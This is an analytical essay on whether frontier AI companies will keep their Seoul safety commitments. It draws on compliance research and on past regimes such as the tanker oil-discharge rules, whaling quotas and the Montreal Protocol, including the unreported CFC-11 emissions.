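# How the frontier AI industry compares with industries behind past regimes, and what that implies for compliance with AI safety commitments

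## The Seoul commitments and regimes that depend on companies

"Frontier AI" usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that build them. Governments have relied heavily on the companies' own promises to keep these models safe. The widest set is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and 20 have now signed.

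Other industries have made promises of this kind for decades. An industry-implemented regime is a treaty, code or pledge that reaches its goal only if private companies change what they do. For example, after a delivery, oil tanker crews used to fill some of the empty cargo tanks with seawater as ballast, wash out the others with more seawater, and pump the oily mixture overboard before reaching port. Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, put the oil left in the tanks at about 0.4% of the cargo, or 400 tons on an average voyage, and the total at a million or more metric tons a year. Governments negotiated a treaty against the practice, the International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships (MARPOL), but it makes the sea cleaner only if captains keep the oil on board and owners pay for the right equipment.

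A forecaster estimating how well AI companies will keep their commitments has reason to start with a reference class, the record of similar past cases. The details of a single new case can support almost any story, whereas a record provides a base rate that the forecaster can then adjust for those details. The Seoul commitments are two and a half years old and cover twenty companies, which is too little experience to establish a base rate alone.

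### What the companies promised

The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments on 21 May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the original signatories. Nine are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Inflection AI. Cohere is Canadian, Mistral AI is French and Zhipu AI is Chinese. Naver and Samsung Electronics are South Korean, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are from the United Arab Emirates. *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024), by the law firm Freshfields, describes the presence of both American and Chinese companies as particularly significant, given how differently the two countries regulate technology.

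The British government updated the list on 7 February 2025, increasing the number of companies from sixteen to twenty. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported that the new companies were the chip designer Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI. The next summit opened in Paris the following Monday. Read literally, the text gave these four companies a weekend to meet the summit deadline, while the others had almost nine months.

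The text itself is short. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy, has eight numbered paragraphs, and four promises in it matter most here:

- Assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
- Set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless the company adequately reduces them, and explain how it chose those thresholds.
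- Publish a safety framework, a document that sets out the thresholds, the tests and what the company will do if a model crosses a threshold. The deadline was the Paris summit, which *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) dates to 10–11 February 2025.
- In the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if nothing the company can do will keep the risks below the thresholds.

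The commitments give companies considerable discretion. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate". A company may keep information from the public if disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. The commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a signatory that has fallen behind the leaders can argue that it has no covered model. Companies may also change their approach as the science develops, provided they explain the change publicly.

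The commitments are voluntary, and their text sets no penalties and creates no inspector. Each company promises to explain how, "if at all", outsiders help check that it follows its own framework. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Prize winner who led the first international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the commitments in the government's press release but said they "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

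There was already some reason to doubt that companies would comply. At the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four major developers had agreed to open their systems to testing before release. Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of the four had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). Political interest in the Seoul deadline also faded before it arrived. The Paris summit dwelt on the benefits of AI more than its risks, as Wilhelm (2025) observed in *AI Policy Corner*, so a company that missed the deadline did so under less scrutiny. Governments have still kept using voluntary commitments, including the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities in September 2026 (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding'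 safety commitments*) and the Dumfries House Principles that December (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

### Cheap promises and a costly one

The four promises differ greatly in cost. Publishing a framework takes staff time and some legal caution. Assessing a model costs more because testers need skill, access and computing power, but the company still has a model to sell afterwards. Withholding a model or halting its development can mean writing off the cost of training it and giving up revenue and market position to rivals who carry on. A single compliance rate for the Seoul commitments would describe neither the promises that cost very little nor those that could cost billions of dollars, so publishing and assessing need a separate forecast from withholding and halting.

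Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all adopted frameworks before Seoul, and the drafters of the commitments drew on them, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation. These companies had already met the promise to publish a framework when they made it, so their compliance is little evidence of whether the pledge changed companies' behaviour. The companies without a framework in May 2024 are a better test, and the results there are mixed. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

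A company can also keep the easier promise, to publish a framework, without making the harder one any firmer. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria and gave them low scores. The commitments were so vague that a reader could hardly predict what a company would do or tell afterwards whether it had done it. Half a year later, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) acknowledged that five leading developers had published fuller versions of their frameworks as legal deadlines in the US and EU approached. Its reviewers still judged that the frameworks had "weak teeth", because some lacked numerical thresholds, properly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

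*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) takes a more favorable view of the promise to withhold, calling it a strong pre-commitment that puts emergency prevention ahead of commercial pressure. That seems too generous, because the promise applies only when a company's own assessment finds that a model exceeds the company's own threshold and the company also concludes that no safeguard will bring the risk down. A company with loose thresholds, or with high confidence in its safeguards, would never have to withhold a model. If a signatory releases every model on schedule, outsiders can't tell whether it ignored the promise or kept it and never met the conditions for withholding.

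### Five features of an industry

Five features of an industry plausibly affect whether its companies keep promises like these. The tanker treaty helps illustrate each one because it contained two quite different kinds of rule. One limited how much oil a captain could discharge, and the other required owners to install equipment such as segregated ballast tanks, which keep ballast water away from the cargo.

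Producer concentration is how few companies account for most of the regulated activity. If five companies build nearly all the products that matter, a regime works once those five comply, but if production is spread across five thousand, thousands of them have to comply.

The cost of compliance is what a company gives up by following a rule, including lost sales, and it can be negative if compliance saves money. In Mitchell's figures, segregated ballast tanks added $5 million to the price of a tanker and $1,500 to every voyage, with no economic benefit to the owner; careful handling of the oily residue could save $17,000 a voyage in oil that would otherwise go overboard. It also matters who pays and who gains. Oil companies, which owned the cargo, were keen on the strictest discharge limit partly because it forced independent tanker owners to conserve the oil. An independent owner carrying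 somebody else's oil presumably saw less of that $17,000.

Observability is how easily an outsider can detect a breach without the company's help. An inspector in any port could see whether a tanker had the required tanks, but catching a captain who discharged too much oil far from shore usually took aircraft or naval patrols. This difference seems to have mattered more than the cost of complying. Mitchell's *Regime Design Matters* found much higher compliance with the equipment rule than with the discharge limits, although both gave owners or operators strong economic reasons to cheat and applied to the same countries over the same years.

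Some of the Seoul commitments are likewise easier to check than others. Anyone can see online whether a company has published a framework, but *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) acknowledges that it often remains unclear whether the company follows it. Anthropic and G42 have committed to commissioning outside reviews of their compliance. Such reviews would help, but they would not make the companies more observable in the sense used here, because a reviewer hired by the company sees only what the company agrees to show.

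Pace of technical change is how fast the regulated product changes relative to the time it takes to write and revise a rule about it. MARPOL's equipment rules set different requirements for large tankers built before 1980, between 1980 and 1982, and later. Tankers stay in service for decades, so such rules have time to work. When OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023, its latest public model was GPT-4, which it has since replaced several times. A safety test designed for one model may miss what its successor can do, so a company can honestly keep a commitment that no longer covers the risks of its newer models.

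The remaining feature is the availability of substitutes. People use "substitute" for two things that push compliance in opposite directions. A compliant substitute is a product or process that a company can use or sell in place of the restricted one. For example, tanker crews could wash tanks with crude oil instead of seawater, so owners could keep operating within the rules. An AI company that finds a model too dangerous to release might sell a less capable version, or the same model with stronger safeguards. The better the compliant substitute, the less a company loses by keeping its commitments.

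Outside supply, meaning the restricted product offered by companies that did not sign, makes compliance harder. A signatory that withholds a model loses customers to companies that still sell an equivalent, and the harm it meant to prevent may happen anyway. Such suppliers can appear quickly. In the weeks before the Paris summit, the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which is not among the twenty, released a sophisticated free model, and Nvidia's share price fell sharply. Some companies outside the Seoul list have made other promises, since 17 Chinese developers made a separate set of voluntary safety commitments in 2024. Still, an industry with many "substitutes" could be easy or nearly impossible to regulate, depending on which kind it has, so the two kinds need separate scores.

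### Three senses of success

People who call a regime a success may mean that its parties comply formally, that they comply in their behaviour, or that the harm the regime targets declines. Formal compliance is doing the paperwork, such as signing, reporting and publishing on time. Behavioural compliance is acting as the rule requires, whether or not anyone is told.

Commercial whaling shows how far reported compliance can differ from actual behaviour. From 1946 an international convention governed the industry, and member states had to report their catches to the International Whaling Commission, which set catch quotas and minimum sizes. States filed the reports, so compliance looked good on paper, but actual behaviour was mixed. *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (Raustiala, 2000) points out that for most of the regime's history the total quotas roughly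 matched what the industry wanted to catch anyway, so fleets could keep to them without effort. Fleets broke the rules that did constrain them. *What's the catch?* (Ivashchenko and Clapham, 2015) estimates that 178,811 Soviet catches went unreported over the thirty years from 1948, a figure researchers reconstructed from secret industry records after the Soviet Union collapsed.

Ivashchenko and Clapham studied the Japanese factory fleets. In 1968 and 1969 these fleets reported that 97.3% of the female sperm whales they killed in the North Pacific met the legal minimum length. In the secret Soviet records for the same ocean and years, the figure is 6.6%. Japan's count of large females fell sharply after independent observers began boarding factory ships in 1972, and Ivashchenko and Clapham conclude that the fleets had falsified the lengths. A Japanese biologist who had worked on the ships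 told them that the reported number of whales was probably accurate, which would mean that the fleets followed one rule and broke another. Regulation failed to protect the whales, and Soviet whalers alone probably killed most of the right whales in the eastern North Pacific. Whaling is an imperfect guide to private companies because the Soviet fleets belonged to the state, but the false records would have misled an observer just as badly if the fleets had been private.

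Governments may also comply with a treaty without reporting that they do. The National Academies' *Clean Ships, Clean Ports, Clean Oceans* (1995) describes a review of eight environmental treaties by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, which found that reporting fell far short of what the treaties required. The National Academies caution that a government that fails to report may lack the staff to keep records, and may still be obeying the substance of the treaty.

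Outcomes can also improve while compliance stays poor, if the standard is demanding enough. Raustiala gives the example of Los Angeles, which failed for decades to meet federal air-quality standards. In the late 1980s the city sometimes exceeded the ozone limit on 180 days a year, but by 1999 regulators expected it to do so on fewer than sixty. Many things besides the law may have cleaned the air, so Raustiala prefers to judge a rule by the change in behaviour it causes rather than by the state of the underlying problem.

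For the Seoul commitments, formal compliance means that a company published a safety framework by 10 February 2025. Behavioural compliance means that it assesses its models as promised, respects its thresholds and withholds a model when the thresholds require it. Assessment belongs here even though it is one of the less demanding promises, because a company can describe its tests well and then skip or rush them. The outcome would be fewer severe harms from frontier AI. This is the hardest of the three to judge because severe harms are expected to be rare, so several years without one would not show whether the pledge had made a difference.

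## Why industry structure should affect compliance

A company that has signed a pledge still has to decide whether keeping each promise is worth the cost. Economists and political scientists have studied that decision for sixty years, mostly with polluters, trade associations and treaty members in mind. Much of their argument fits into one condition. A company complies when

c ≤ p·S + m·q·R + b

Here c is the company's cost of compliance, p is the chance that somebody sees a breach, and S is the resulting penalty, which may be a fine or a loss of customers. The middle term is the company's stake in avoiding regulation. In that term, R is what regulation would cost the whole industry, q is how much the company's compliance lowers the chance of regulation, and m is its market share, a rough measure of the share of R it would bear. The last term, b, is the company's private gain from complying,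 such as the profit DuPont could expect from selling substitutes once the ozone treaty restricted its older chemicals.

No single theory contains the whole condition, and the condition leaves out many factors, including companies' attitudes to risk. It is useful for showing which terms an industry's features affect. Concentration raises m and probably q. Observability raises p. A compliant substitute lowers c or raises b, and outside supply raises c. The pace of technical change has no term of its own because it mainly affects how much compliance achieves.

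### Small groups and free riding

Suppose regulation would cost an industry $100 million, compliance costs each company $2 million, and no company expects a penalty or a private gain. If four companies each hold a quarter of the market, and each can cut the chance of regulation by 20 percentage points by complying, the middle term is 0.25 × 0.2 × $100 million = $5 million. That exceeds the $2 million cost of compliance, so all four comply. If there are fifty equal companies, and each can cut the chance by only one point, the middle term is 0.02 × 0.01 × $100 million = $20,000, so none complies.

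The incentive shrinks 250-fold because both m and q fall. Part of the contrast, though, comes from holding the cost at $2 million per company. At that cost, the fifty companies would spend $100 million to avert an expected loss of $50 million, so complying would not be worthwhile even for the group. Smaller companies would probably have lower costs. If the fifty shared the four companies' total cost of $8 million, each would pay $160,000. Each company's compliance would reduce the industry's expected losses by $1 million but its own by only $20,000. The industry would gain if every company complied, but each company does better by leaving compliance to the others, which economists call free riding.

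The economist Mancur Olson set out the general argument in 1965. A collective good is something that a group cannot feasibly withhold from any member once somebody has provided it, such as escape from regulation. Olson reasoned that a member will provide the good alone if its share of the group's gain exceeds the entire cost. The middle term of the condition is that share of the gain, weighted by a probability.

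Olson's reasoning also implies that even a small group will usually provide less of the good than would be best for the group, because each member counts only its own share of the benefit, and that when members differ in size, the largest bears more than its share of the burden. If one of the fifty companies held half the market, and its compliance cut the chance of regulation by ten percentage points, its middle term would be 5. It would comply, and the other 49 would benefit without complying.

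The economist Scott Barrett applied similar reasoning to treaties, which no outside authority can enforce, and concluded that they can do little when many countries share a resource (Barrett 1994). FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, has published a worked example of his approach in which ten identical countries suffer from one another's pollution. Countries that sign the treaty choose the amount of clean-up that maximises their joint benefit, while each country outside it maximises its own benefit.

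| Countries that sign | Net benefit to each signatory | Net benefit to each outsider | Total for all ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

The treaty stops growing at three countries because a fourth would earn 5,600 by joining and 6,200 by staying out. As a result, the ten countries collect only about 12% of the gain that full cooperation would bring. Each of the three members stays because the other two would cut back their own clean-up if it left. That threat is weak in a large treaty, since one departure barely changes how much clean-up the remaining members want to do.

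Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, proves Olson's conjecture that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation, but finds that the number depends on the problem. The limit can be lower than three for some problems and at least 200 for others. A forecaster therefore can't predict much about compliance from the fact that twenty companies have signed the Seoul commitments without also knowing what each company gains and loses.

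The promise to withhold a dangerous model is also vulnerable to companies that don't join in. Olson contrasted polluters who clean a river with companies that agree to hold back output. A neighbour who does nothing about the river gets clean water without taking any away from those who clean it. But a single company that refuses to hold back output can take the customers the others give up, so that type of agreement often needs everybody. Publishing a safety framework is more like cleaning the river, since a rival that publishes nothing takes nothing from those that do. Withholding a model is more like holding back output, so the promise depends heavily on what companies outside the agreement can supply. Olson allowed that a holdout does less damage if its costs climb steeply as it expands, and a shortage of computing power might limit an AI rival in that way, at least for a time.

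### Complying to forestall a law

The middle term assumes that companies sometimes behave well to avoid regulation. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, model this in three stages. Companies first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether to organise and lobby for a law, which takes money and effort. Finally, the companies sell their product under whatever rules result. Companies can prevent the lobbying by cutting just enough pollution that a law is no longer worth the money and effort to consumers.

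How much companies do voluntarily depends on how hard it is for consumers to organise. If it is extremely hard, no law is coming and companies do nothing. As it gets easier, they do more, but if it becomes very easy, buying off consumers may cost more than fighting them, and voluntary effort can collapse. In the condition, q is close to zero both when regulation is out of the question and when it will arrive whatever the company does. Pledges should work best between these extremes, while legislators are still undecided.

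Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea on seventeen toxic chemicals whose release American law did not then restrict. Emissions fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. Releases per dollar of output were lower in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, even after a statistical correction for any effect of pollution on membership. This supports the idea, but it can't show how much of the 40% drop was due to fear of regulation. Factories were also adopting cleaner processes, and the government had begun publishing what each plant released, which could have embarrassed companies into action even without the threat of a law.

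Companies still free ride in this model, so those that can't coordinate forestall a law in fewer circumstances than those that can. But a company will do its part if its contribution is pivotal, meaning that the law would pass if it didn't contribute. This suggests that governments partly control q. A legislature that announced it would act if any major developer broke its commitments would make every developer pivotal, whereas one that judged the industry by its average would leave each developer with little influence.

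People also disagree about whether the public should welcome companies forestalling a law in this way. In the model, consumers end up at least as well off as if they had fought for the law, because otherwise they would have fought for it. This result assumes that consumers know what the companies have done. It applies poorly to AI, because outsiders can measure a factory's emissions much more easily than they can check how a developer tested an AI model.

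### Signing without complying

Penalties often fall on companies that don't deserve them. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and investors marked down the shares of other chemical companies as well. The industry's trade association complained that its members were all "tarred by the same brush". Lenox (2003) explains in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* that customers, activists and legislators who can't tell a careful company from a careless one treat them alike, so the industry's reputation becomes a collective good.

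Observability therefore affects both the chance of getting caught and who bears the penalty. Suppose a breach does $4 million of damage to reputations and outsiders notice half of all breaches. If they can identify the culprit, its expected penalty is $2 million, just enough to offset the $2 million cost of compliance in the earlier example. If they blame all fifty companies equally, the culprit's expected penalty is only $40,000.

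An industry can respond by writing a code and inviting companies to join it, but the code may attract the wrong companies. Careless companies have the most to gain from a membership that makes them look responsible or helps them in court. Economists call this adverse selection, and Lenox reports signs of it in Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's code. Companies may also become less careful once they have joined, a problem known as moral hazard. In both cases a company gains from joining whether or not it follows the code, so that gain can explain why it signs but doesn't belong in b.

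Lenox sorts companies by whether they join and whether they actually restrain themselves. Leaders do both, laggards join without changing, and free riders do neither. Loners restrain themselves for their own reasons but don't join, sometimes because joining would associate them with badly behaved companies. A list of signatories doesn't distinguish leaders from laggards, and neither does a list of companies that have published safety frameworks.

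One remedy is to check members and expel those that fail. Lenox found that codes that had avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members, which less successful codes lacked. An industry can do little more on its own, because competition law prevents companies from jointly boycotting a rival, and a company facing punishment can leave. The Seoul commitments do not even provide for expulsion, so p·S consists almost entirely of embarrassment and lost business.

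Small penalties do not always mean poor compliance, however. *Truth or Consequences?* (Livernois and McKenna, 1996) examines why a surprisingly large share of companies meet pollution standards even though the expected penalty for breaking them is low. It extends the usual model by requiring companies to report their own emissions, and finds that, under plausible conditions, lower fines produce higher compliance, presumably because a heavy fine gives violators a reason to lie. Predicting widespread cheating from p·S alone would have been wrong for these companies.

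### Rules that go stale

Technical change can reduce the share of dangerous activity that a rule covers. If that share halves every h years, a fraction 0.5^(t/h) of the original coverage remains after t years. Two and a half years after the Seoul commitments were made, about 84% of their original coverage would remain if h were ten years, 42% if h were two, and 18% if h were one. Nobody has measured h for AI safety commitments, and coverage may fall in jumps when a new type of model appears, so these figures only illustrate how sensitive the result is to h.

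Compliance statistics would not show this decline in coverage, and might improve, since a rule aimed at last year's models is easier to follow. Rewriting the rule every h years keeps coverage from falling below half. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) describes how treaties can be updated without slow formal amendments. Some give a standing body the power to interpret the text, and others put technical matters in an annex that the parties can change by vote. The body that oversees civil aviation can issue binding safety rules, though members may often opt out. Under the Seoul commitments, each company revises its own framework, which is faster than any treaty procedure but allows a company to loosen its rules while it updates them.

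### High compliance with easy promises

A regime's good compliance record may be weak evidence that its members would keep harder promises. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, illustrate the problem with a school board member who finds that the orchestras in her district, which have lost three-quarters of their rehearsals, make no more mistakes at concerts than those in a district that made no cuts. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, but the orchestras may have switched to easier music. Governments likewise choose which treaties to sign, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

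Downs and colleagues call a treaty deep if it requires its parties to act very differently from how they would have acted without it. In their example, two countries charge each other tariffs of 100%. Both gain from cutting tariffs together, but each gains more by cheating, and as the cuts get larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a cut of 5%, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. Deeper treaties need stronger punishment, and beyond some depth no punishment is enough.

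Past agreements suggest that deeper commitments need stronger enforcement, though scholars who hold that view chose these cases. American and Soviet negotiators in the 1970s agreed to arms limits that mostly left existing plans alone, and the second agreement left room for nuclear weapons to increase by 50–70%. The more ambitious Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s ran into frequent cheating. It capped converted aircraft carriers at 33,000 tons, and the United States built two of nearly 36,000. In trade, governments approved retaliation only once under the old GATT system, but when they agreed to much deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also made approval nearly automatic.

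Chayes and Chayes had already answered much of this. They argue that a treaty should suit its parties, because no state has to sign one, and that widespread cheating usually means the original bargain was bad. They add that a loose agreement may lead to more serious attention to a problem. In their account, once a government has adopted a rule, its officials follow it by routine, and anyone who proposes breaking it has to win the argument. They think most breaches do not come from a deliberate calculation of advantage. Tallberg, in *Paths to Compliance*, describes the two camps as the enforcement and management schools. The enforcement school relies on monitoring and sanctions, while the management school relies on solving problems together and building the capacity to comply.

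Parts of this reply apply quite well to companies. If a developer has written a safety test into its release procedure, the test will probably happen unless somebody argues for skipping it. But Chayes and Chayes also rely on states' sense that treaties legally bind them, and a voluntary pledge isn't legally binding. They sometimes trusted reported compliance too much. They cite whaling as a regime whose members complied fully with their quotas, which the secret Soviet records disprove.

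Evidence from frontier AI partly supports both camps. Leading developers published fuller frameworks in 2026, as one would expect if loose promises mature, but they did so as legal deadlines approached, which the enforcement camp would predict. The objection from Downs and colleagues implies that a 90% compliance rate under a regime that required little is evidence about whether developers will publish a framework, but very weak evidence about whether they will withhold a model.

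### Whether concentration really helps

Hardly anyone disputes that compliance suffers when it costs more or when breaches are harder to see. The effect of industry concentration is much less certain. If four companies can share the burden of good behaviour because they are few, they can share the cost of a lobbyist for the same reason, as Olson stressed. He cited a count of 421 trade associations in the American metal products industry, 153 of which had fewer than twenty members, and thought this small size explained much of the political power of particular industries.

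In the earlier example, suppose each of the four companies could cut the chance of regulation by the same 20 points by spending $1 million on lobbying, half the cost of complying. Together they could remove up to 80 points of risk. Compliance would then have little risk left to reduce, so q would shrink and the case for complying would weaken. A concentrated industry may therefore keep its pledges better or lobby to remove the threat that made them worth keeping, depending on which is cheaper.

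Maxwell and colleagues also find that the number of companies has an ambiguous effect. Having more companies increases free riding, but it may also change how strict a law would be, and so how much voluntary effort is needed to prevent one. They point to a 1995 study by Arora and Cason, which found more voluntary pollution control in unconcentrated industries, the opposite of what Olson's argument about small groups would suggest.

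Researchers also differ over whether governments should help companies act together. Maxwell and colleagues favour competition rules that let an industry coordinate its voluntary clean-up, since coordination reduces free riding. Lenox agrees that coordination could let leading companies punish those that shirk, but warns that they might also use it to fix prices or shut out smaller rivals. This danger seems greater when companies promise to withhold a product than when they promise to test it, because companies that agree to hold back sales are already acting much like a cartel.

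## Case histories of treaties carried out by companies

A concentrated industry can use its strength to fight regulation or to shape it, and the makers of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) did both within about a dozen years. CFCs are cheap, stable chemicals that were once used as refrigerants, aerosol propellants, solvents and foaming agents. In 1974 two chemists proposed that chlorine from CFCs was destroying the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed rich countries to halving their CFC production and consumption by 1998, and amendments in 1990 and 1992 replaced that cut with a ban.

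### DuPont's change of mind

Fewer than half a dozen companies dominated the business. The largest was DuPont, which in the mid-1970s had more than half of American capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*. (This is James Maxwell, not the economist behind the model of self-regulation.)

DuPont at first resisted regulation. It promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat, but asked Congress to wait two or three years for the science. Some customers acted before Congress did. Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would drop CFCs from its aerosols, other consumer brands followed, and federal agencies then banned most aerosol uses. European governments rejected a ban, so their producers kept selling. Maxwell and Briscoe put the loss to American manufacturers at about 20% of the global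 market, and the resulting overcapacity kept real prices flat for more than a decade. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed in 1980 to regulate the other uses, DuPont helped organise a trade association to oppose it. DuPont also stopped funding research on alternatives, since customers wouldn't pay more for them while CFCs were on sale.

In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was disappearing far faster than anyone had predicted. The next year two DuPont scientists calculated that growing CFC production would significantly deplete ozone in almost every scenario they tried. One of them, Joe Steed, also believed that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. In September 1986 DuPont endorsed international limits on CFCs. In March 1988, less than a week after a scientific panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the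 northern hemisphere, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

Maxwell and Briscoe attribute the change largely to profit. The two main CFCs earned little, and DuPont had to give large customers heavy discounts. It expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and making them would take hundreds of millions of dollars and advanced chemical engineering, which would keep smaller rivals out. But only governments could create a market at those prices, and DuPont wanted a treaty that gave European producers no advantage. In the compliance condition, b was large for DuPont, and the threat of a stricter American law gave it more to lose by resisting.

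DuPont backed international limits on CFCs in 1986, a year before aircraft measurements tied the Antarctic ozone hole to chlorine. That doesn't quite fit the claim by Richard Heckert, its chairman at the time, that the company had acted as soon as hard evidence appeared, although its own scientists' calculations probably influenced the decision. DuPont also had little to lose, since CFCs brought in only 2.2% of its revenue in 1986, according to figures cited in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023). An AI developer whose whole business is frontier models would lose far more by abandoning its product.

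The gain was smaller than DuPont had hoped. Electronics manufacturers, its most profitable remaining customers, switched to water-based cleaning or to processes that needed no cleaning. Congress taxed windfall profits on CFCs and restricted HCFCs, substitutes that still contain some chlorine. DuPont had planned to meet up to 40% of future demand with HCFCs.

### Whether the substitutes were ready

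Many accounts treat the Montreal Protocol as an easy case because substitutes already existed. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote that American manufacturers had already begun moving to safe alternatives, and the New York Times said much the same in 2002. Barrett's theory of treaties also predicts that countries cooperate on a large scale only when it costs them little. If these accounts are right, the protocol's good record mostly reflects what companies would have done anyway.

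Dugoua tested this view with patents. She listed 14 molecules that experts at the time considered the best candidates to replace CFCs, then searched American patents for every name each molecule goes by. For comparison she used hazardous air pollutants, which are industrial chemicals with similar uses but no link to ozone. She picked the 28 whose patent counts had the most similar trend before 1987, and stopped the comparison in 1992 because American regulation of those pollutants was about to tighten.

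Before the treaty, an average candidate molecule appeared in 5.4 patents a year. From 1988 to 1992 it appeared in about 21 more per year than expected from the comparison group, an increase of almost 400%. A second method combines all 14 molecules and compares them with a weighted mix of pollutants that matched their earlier patent record. It finds 84 extra patents a year, an increase of about 135%. The 135% estimate seems more reliable, because many patents mention several of the molecules and the first method counts those patents more than once.

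Dugoua found that patenting on the substitutes rose gradually after the treaty was signed, with no spike in the first months. If companies had already developed substitutes in secret, they should have rushed to patent them before competitors did, because the treaty made them valuable. Of the 566 companies that patented on the substitutes after 1987, 87% had never done so before. But within weeks of the signing, DuPont and its rival Allied filed some patents that other inventors later cited heavily, so they probably had a head start on part of the technology.

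The study can't fully separate the treaty's effect from that of other events in those years. Scientists confirmed the cause of the ozone hole in March 1988, and the United States might have regulated CFCs on its own. Dugoua shows that consumer pressure was probably not the main cause, since patents also rose sharply for almost all of the six substitutes that consumers never encountered. Her estimate also includes the effect of the later amendments and the national laws that put them into force.

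The two views conflict less than they seem to. Chemists had known the candidate molecules for decades, and one was already in large-scale production. Companies still had to learn whether the others were toxic, how to make them cheaply in bulk and how to adapt equipment to them. They could meet the first targets through recycling and more careful use while they did that research, which lowered the expected cost of the stricter targets that followed. Downs and colleagues would call the 1987 agreement shallow, and Dugoua largely agrees, but she argues that a modest agreement can lead to deeper ones if it is binding. The protocol limited outside supply by restricting trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and the Seoul commitments have no similar provision.

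Behavioural compliance with the Montreal Protocol has been very high, measured by the weight of chemicals. Production and consumption of CFCs fell by more than 80% within a decade. The ozone layer is also recovering, though slowly. The UN-backed scientific assessment of 2022 projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

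### The unreported CFC-11

Formal compliance was also nearly perfect, but for several years it was misleading. Governments report their own production under the protocol, and by 2010 their reports showed almost no new CFC-11, a chemical used mainly in insulating foam. CFC-11 survives in the atmosphere for about fifty years, so its concentration should have fallen smoothly. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported in *Nature* that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tons a year, or roughly a quarter, and that the source was probably in eastern Asia.

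In 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues used data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the increase in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. China stepped up enforcement, and Montzka's group reported in 2021 that global emissions had fallen to about their earlier level by 2019.

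The extra emissions amounted to only a few per cent of CFC-11 production at its peak in the 1980s. They came from small factories and hidden suppliers, and the concentration of the original industry did not prevent them because others could now make the chemical. Detection took about six years and relied on measuring the gas, which mixes through the whole atmosphere and stays there, whereas a developer that skips a safety test leaves no such trace.

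### Two rules for the same tankers

Mitchell's *Regime Design Matters* measures how much compliance differed between the tanker treaty's discharge limits and its equipment rule. The discharge rule limited a tanker to discharging one fifteen-thousandth of its cargo capacity into the sea on each voyage back to load, almost 98% less than the average at the time. Crews could meet this limit without new equipment by using "load on top", a procedure Shell had developed. They collected the oily water in one tank, drained the water from under the oil and loaded the next cargo on top of what remained.

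Surveys by oil companies from 1972 to 1977 found that their own tankers discharged about three times the coming legal limit, while those of independent owners, who ran two-thirds of the fleet, discharged about thirty times the limit. The surveys ended just before the limit took legal effect in 1978. The only figures for later years are assumptions, not direct measurements, in studies by the National Academy of Sciences, which put compliance at about 50% of the fleet in 1981 and 80–85% in 1989.

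The equipment figures are much more reliable because they come from a register of ships. At the end of 1991, 94% of large tankers built before 1980 had either segregated ballast tanks or crude oil washing, as the rule required. Among those built from 1980 to 1982, 98% had the required ballast tanks, and 98% of newer ones had both the tanks and crude oil washing. One analyst had predicted in 1978 that the cost of the tanks would make compliance "negligible".

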